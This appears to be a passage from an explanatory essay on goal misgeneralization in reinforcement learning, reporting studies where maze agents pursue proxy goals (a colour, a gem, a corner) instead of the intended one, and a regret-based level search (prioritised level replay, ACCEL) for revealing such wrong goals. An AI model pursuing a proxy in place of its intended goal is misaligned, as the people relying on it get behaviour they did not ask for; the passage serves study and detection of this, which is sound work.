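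Part of the explanation may be that the 2022 mouse could hardly see shapes. Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek examined that test in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. The game shrinks each picture from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent receives it. In the pictures they sampled, this made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. When the objects remained visible, they were only one to four coloured pixels. The mouse may often have gone to the gem because it was the only object it could see. In the 2026 mazes, by contrast, every square was 16 pixels wide.

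Poor visibility isn't the whole explanation, though. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler 5-by-5 maze with clearly visible objects in pure colours, and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seeds, which set the network's starting parameters and the training levels. Most still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many agents chose it, while others kept choosing the gem.

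The reason seems to be how the agents receive colour. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either grid. An agent that relies on the red grid can't easily detect a green line, but it can detect a yellow gem. One that relies on the green grid can detect both, and may then prefer the line. An apparent preference for shape could therefore come from which colour grid the agent happened to rely on.

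Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked whether agents that preferred a green line to a red one also preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The agents tended to, but the first preference accounted for only 56 percent of the variation in the second. They also trained 100 agents on a red line, which appears in only one grid, and expected them all to follow the shape. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly, and the researchers could not say why.

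The 2026 results also vary with the particular colours and shapes. Crosses were the most influential feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least. The agent trained on a red cross mostly followed the shape, but the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. So agents don't always favour shape over colour, even in this one game. Predicting which they will favour requires considering how easily the particular network can pick out each feature against the background.

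Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the same principle to make a proxy more attractive. In their maze with cheese on a dish, they gave the agent, a mouse, six identical copies of the grid showing the dish's position and only one of the grid showing the cheese, to encourage it to follow the dish.

Chance also limits forecasts. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed. One agent was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A forecast of what agents usually learn would not have predicted that agent. Brown and Young trained only one agent on each sequence of goals, so the seed may explain some of the differences they attribute to training history, although the broad patterns held across many sequences.

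### Searching for levels with high regret

A search starts from the agent's losses and doesn't need a theory of which features attract it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues based theirs on regret, the difference between the best return possible in a level and the return the agent can expect there. For a policy $\pi$, a level $\theta$ and the intended goal $R$, it is

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

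A mouse that runs efficiently to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there. If the cheese is a few steps from the start and away from the corner, the mouse's regret is close to 1, the value of the cheese. If the cheese is walled off, the mouse's regret is zero again because no mouse could have reached it.

Ignoring the cheese hardly lowers the average return if it is away from the corner in only one level out of 1,000, but a program that sorts those levels by regret would put that one at the top. In the training method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied, such a program, called the adversary, keeps choosing levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on those. The aim is to find a policy whose regret is small even for the worst mix of levels $\Lambda$:

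$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result for each kind of training. They show that standard training can stop at a policy that perfectly pursues the proxy if distinguishing levels are rare enough. If a share $\beta$ of the levels the policy sees later are distinguishing by a margin $C$, its return can be more than $\beta C$ below the best possible. With $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.8$, for example, it could lose more than 0.72 out of a maximum of 1.

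With the minimax method, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of levels it meets later, as long as the adversary was able to choose those levels. This is because an agent that can see the whole level could play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on the worst mix, and therefore on every other mix.

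Real adversaries can't examine every level. The researchers tested two, prioritised level replay and ACCEL. Prioritised level replay draws levels from the ordinary generator, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest estimates for further training. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the levels it has kept, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and saves the new versions if they produce high regret.

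Both depend on knowing the best possible return in a level. In their three gridworlds, the researchers tested an exact calculation, which in the cheese maze means finding the shortest path, and an estimate based on the highest return the agent had achieved in that level.

| Share of distinguishing levels | Result |
|---|---|
| About 10% | Standard training learned the intended goal in all three games |
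| 1% | Standard training succeeded only in the dish maze, while every regret-based method succeeded in the corner maze |
| 0.001%, the lowest share above zero | ACCEL with exact regret still succeeded in all three games |
| None | ACCEL could succeed if its changes were able to create distinguishing levels |

In most cases, the adversaries selected distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them, as the theory predicts. The methods still failed when such levels became too rare, and those with a weaker adversary or a rougher estimate of regret failed even when the levels were more common.

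The estimate can be wrong in the keys and chests environment. When there are many keys and few chests, an agent is unlikely to get a high return by luck. If it has never opened more than one chest in a level where three are possible, the method takes one as the maximum and calculates zero regret. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than standard training, because it could change levels more freely, which made the effect of the error worse.

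### What the search needs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used their search to train agents, but an observer could also use it to inspect one that has already been trained. If most of the levels with high regret had the cheese away from the corner, that would strongly hint at what had gone wrong. The observer would still have to watch the mouse play those levels, because regret is equally high whether it runs to the corner or gets stuck behind a wall.

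The search's main advantage over forecasting is that nobody has to name the proxy in advance. It requires a reward that is correct in unusual levels as well as ordinary ones. If the mouse had been rewarded for reaching the corner, going there would have produced no regret wherever the cheese was. The search also requires a way to produce levels where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes never moved the cheese out of the corner, so it needed the generator to supply at least a few levels with the cheese elsewhere.

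CoinRun meets the first requirement, but its original generator does not meet the second, so a search limited to that generator would never have revealed the wrong goal. A program that could move objects in a level might have found the problem even if nobody suspected that the wall mattered, but only if its designer had made the coin one of the movable objects.
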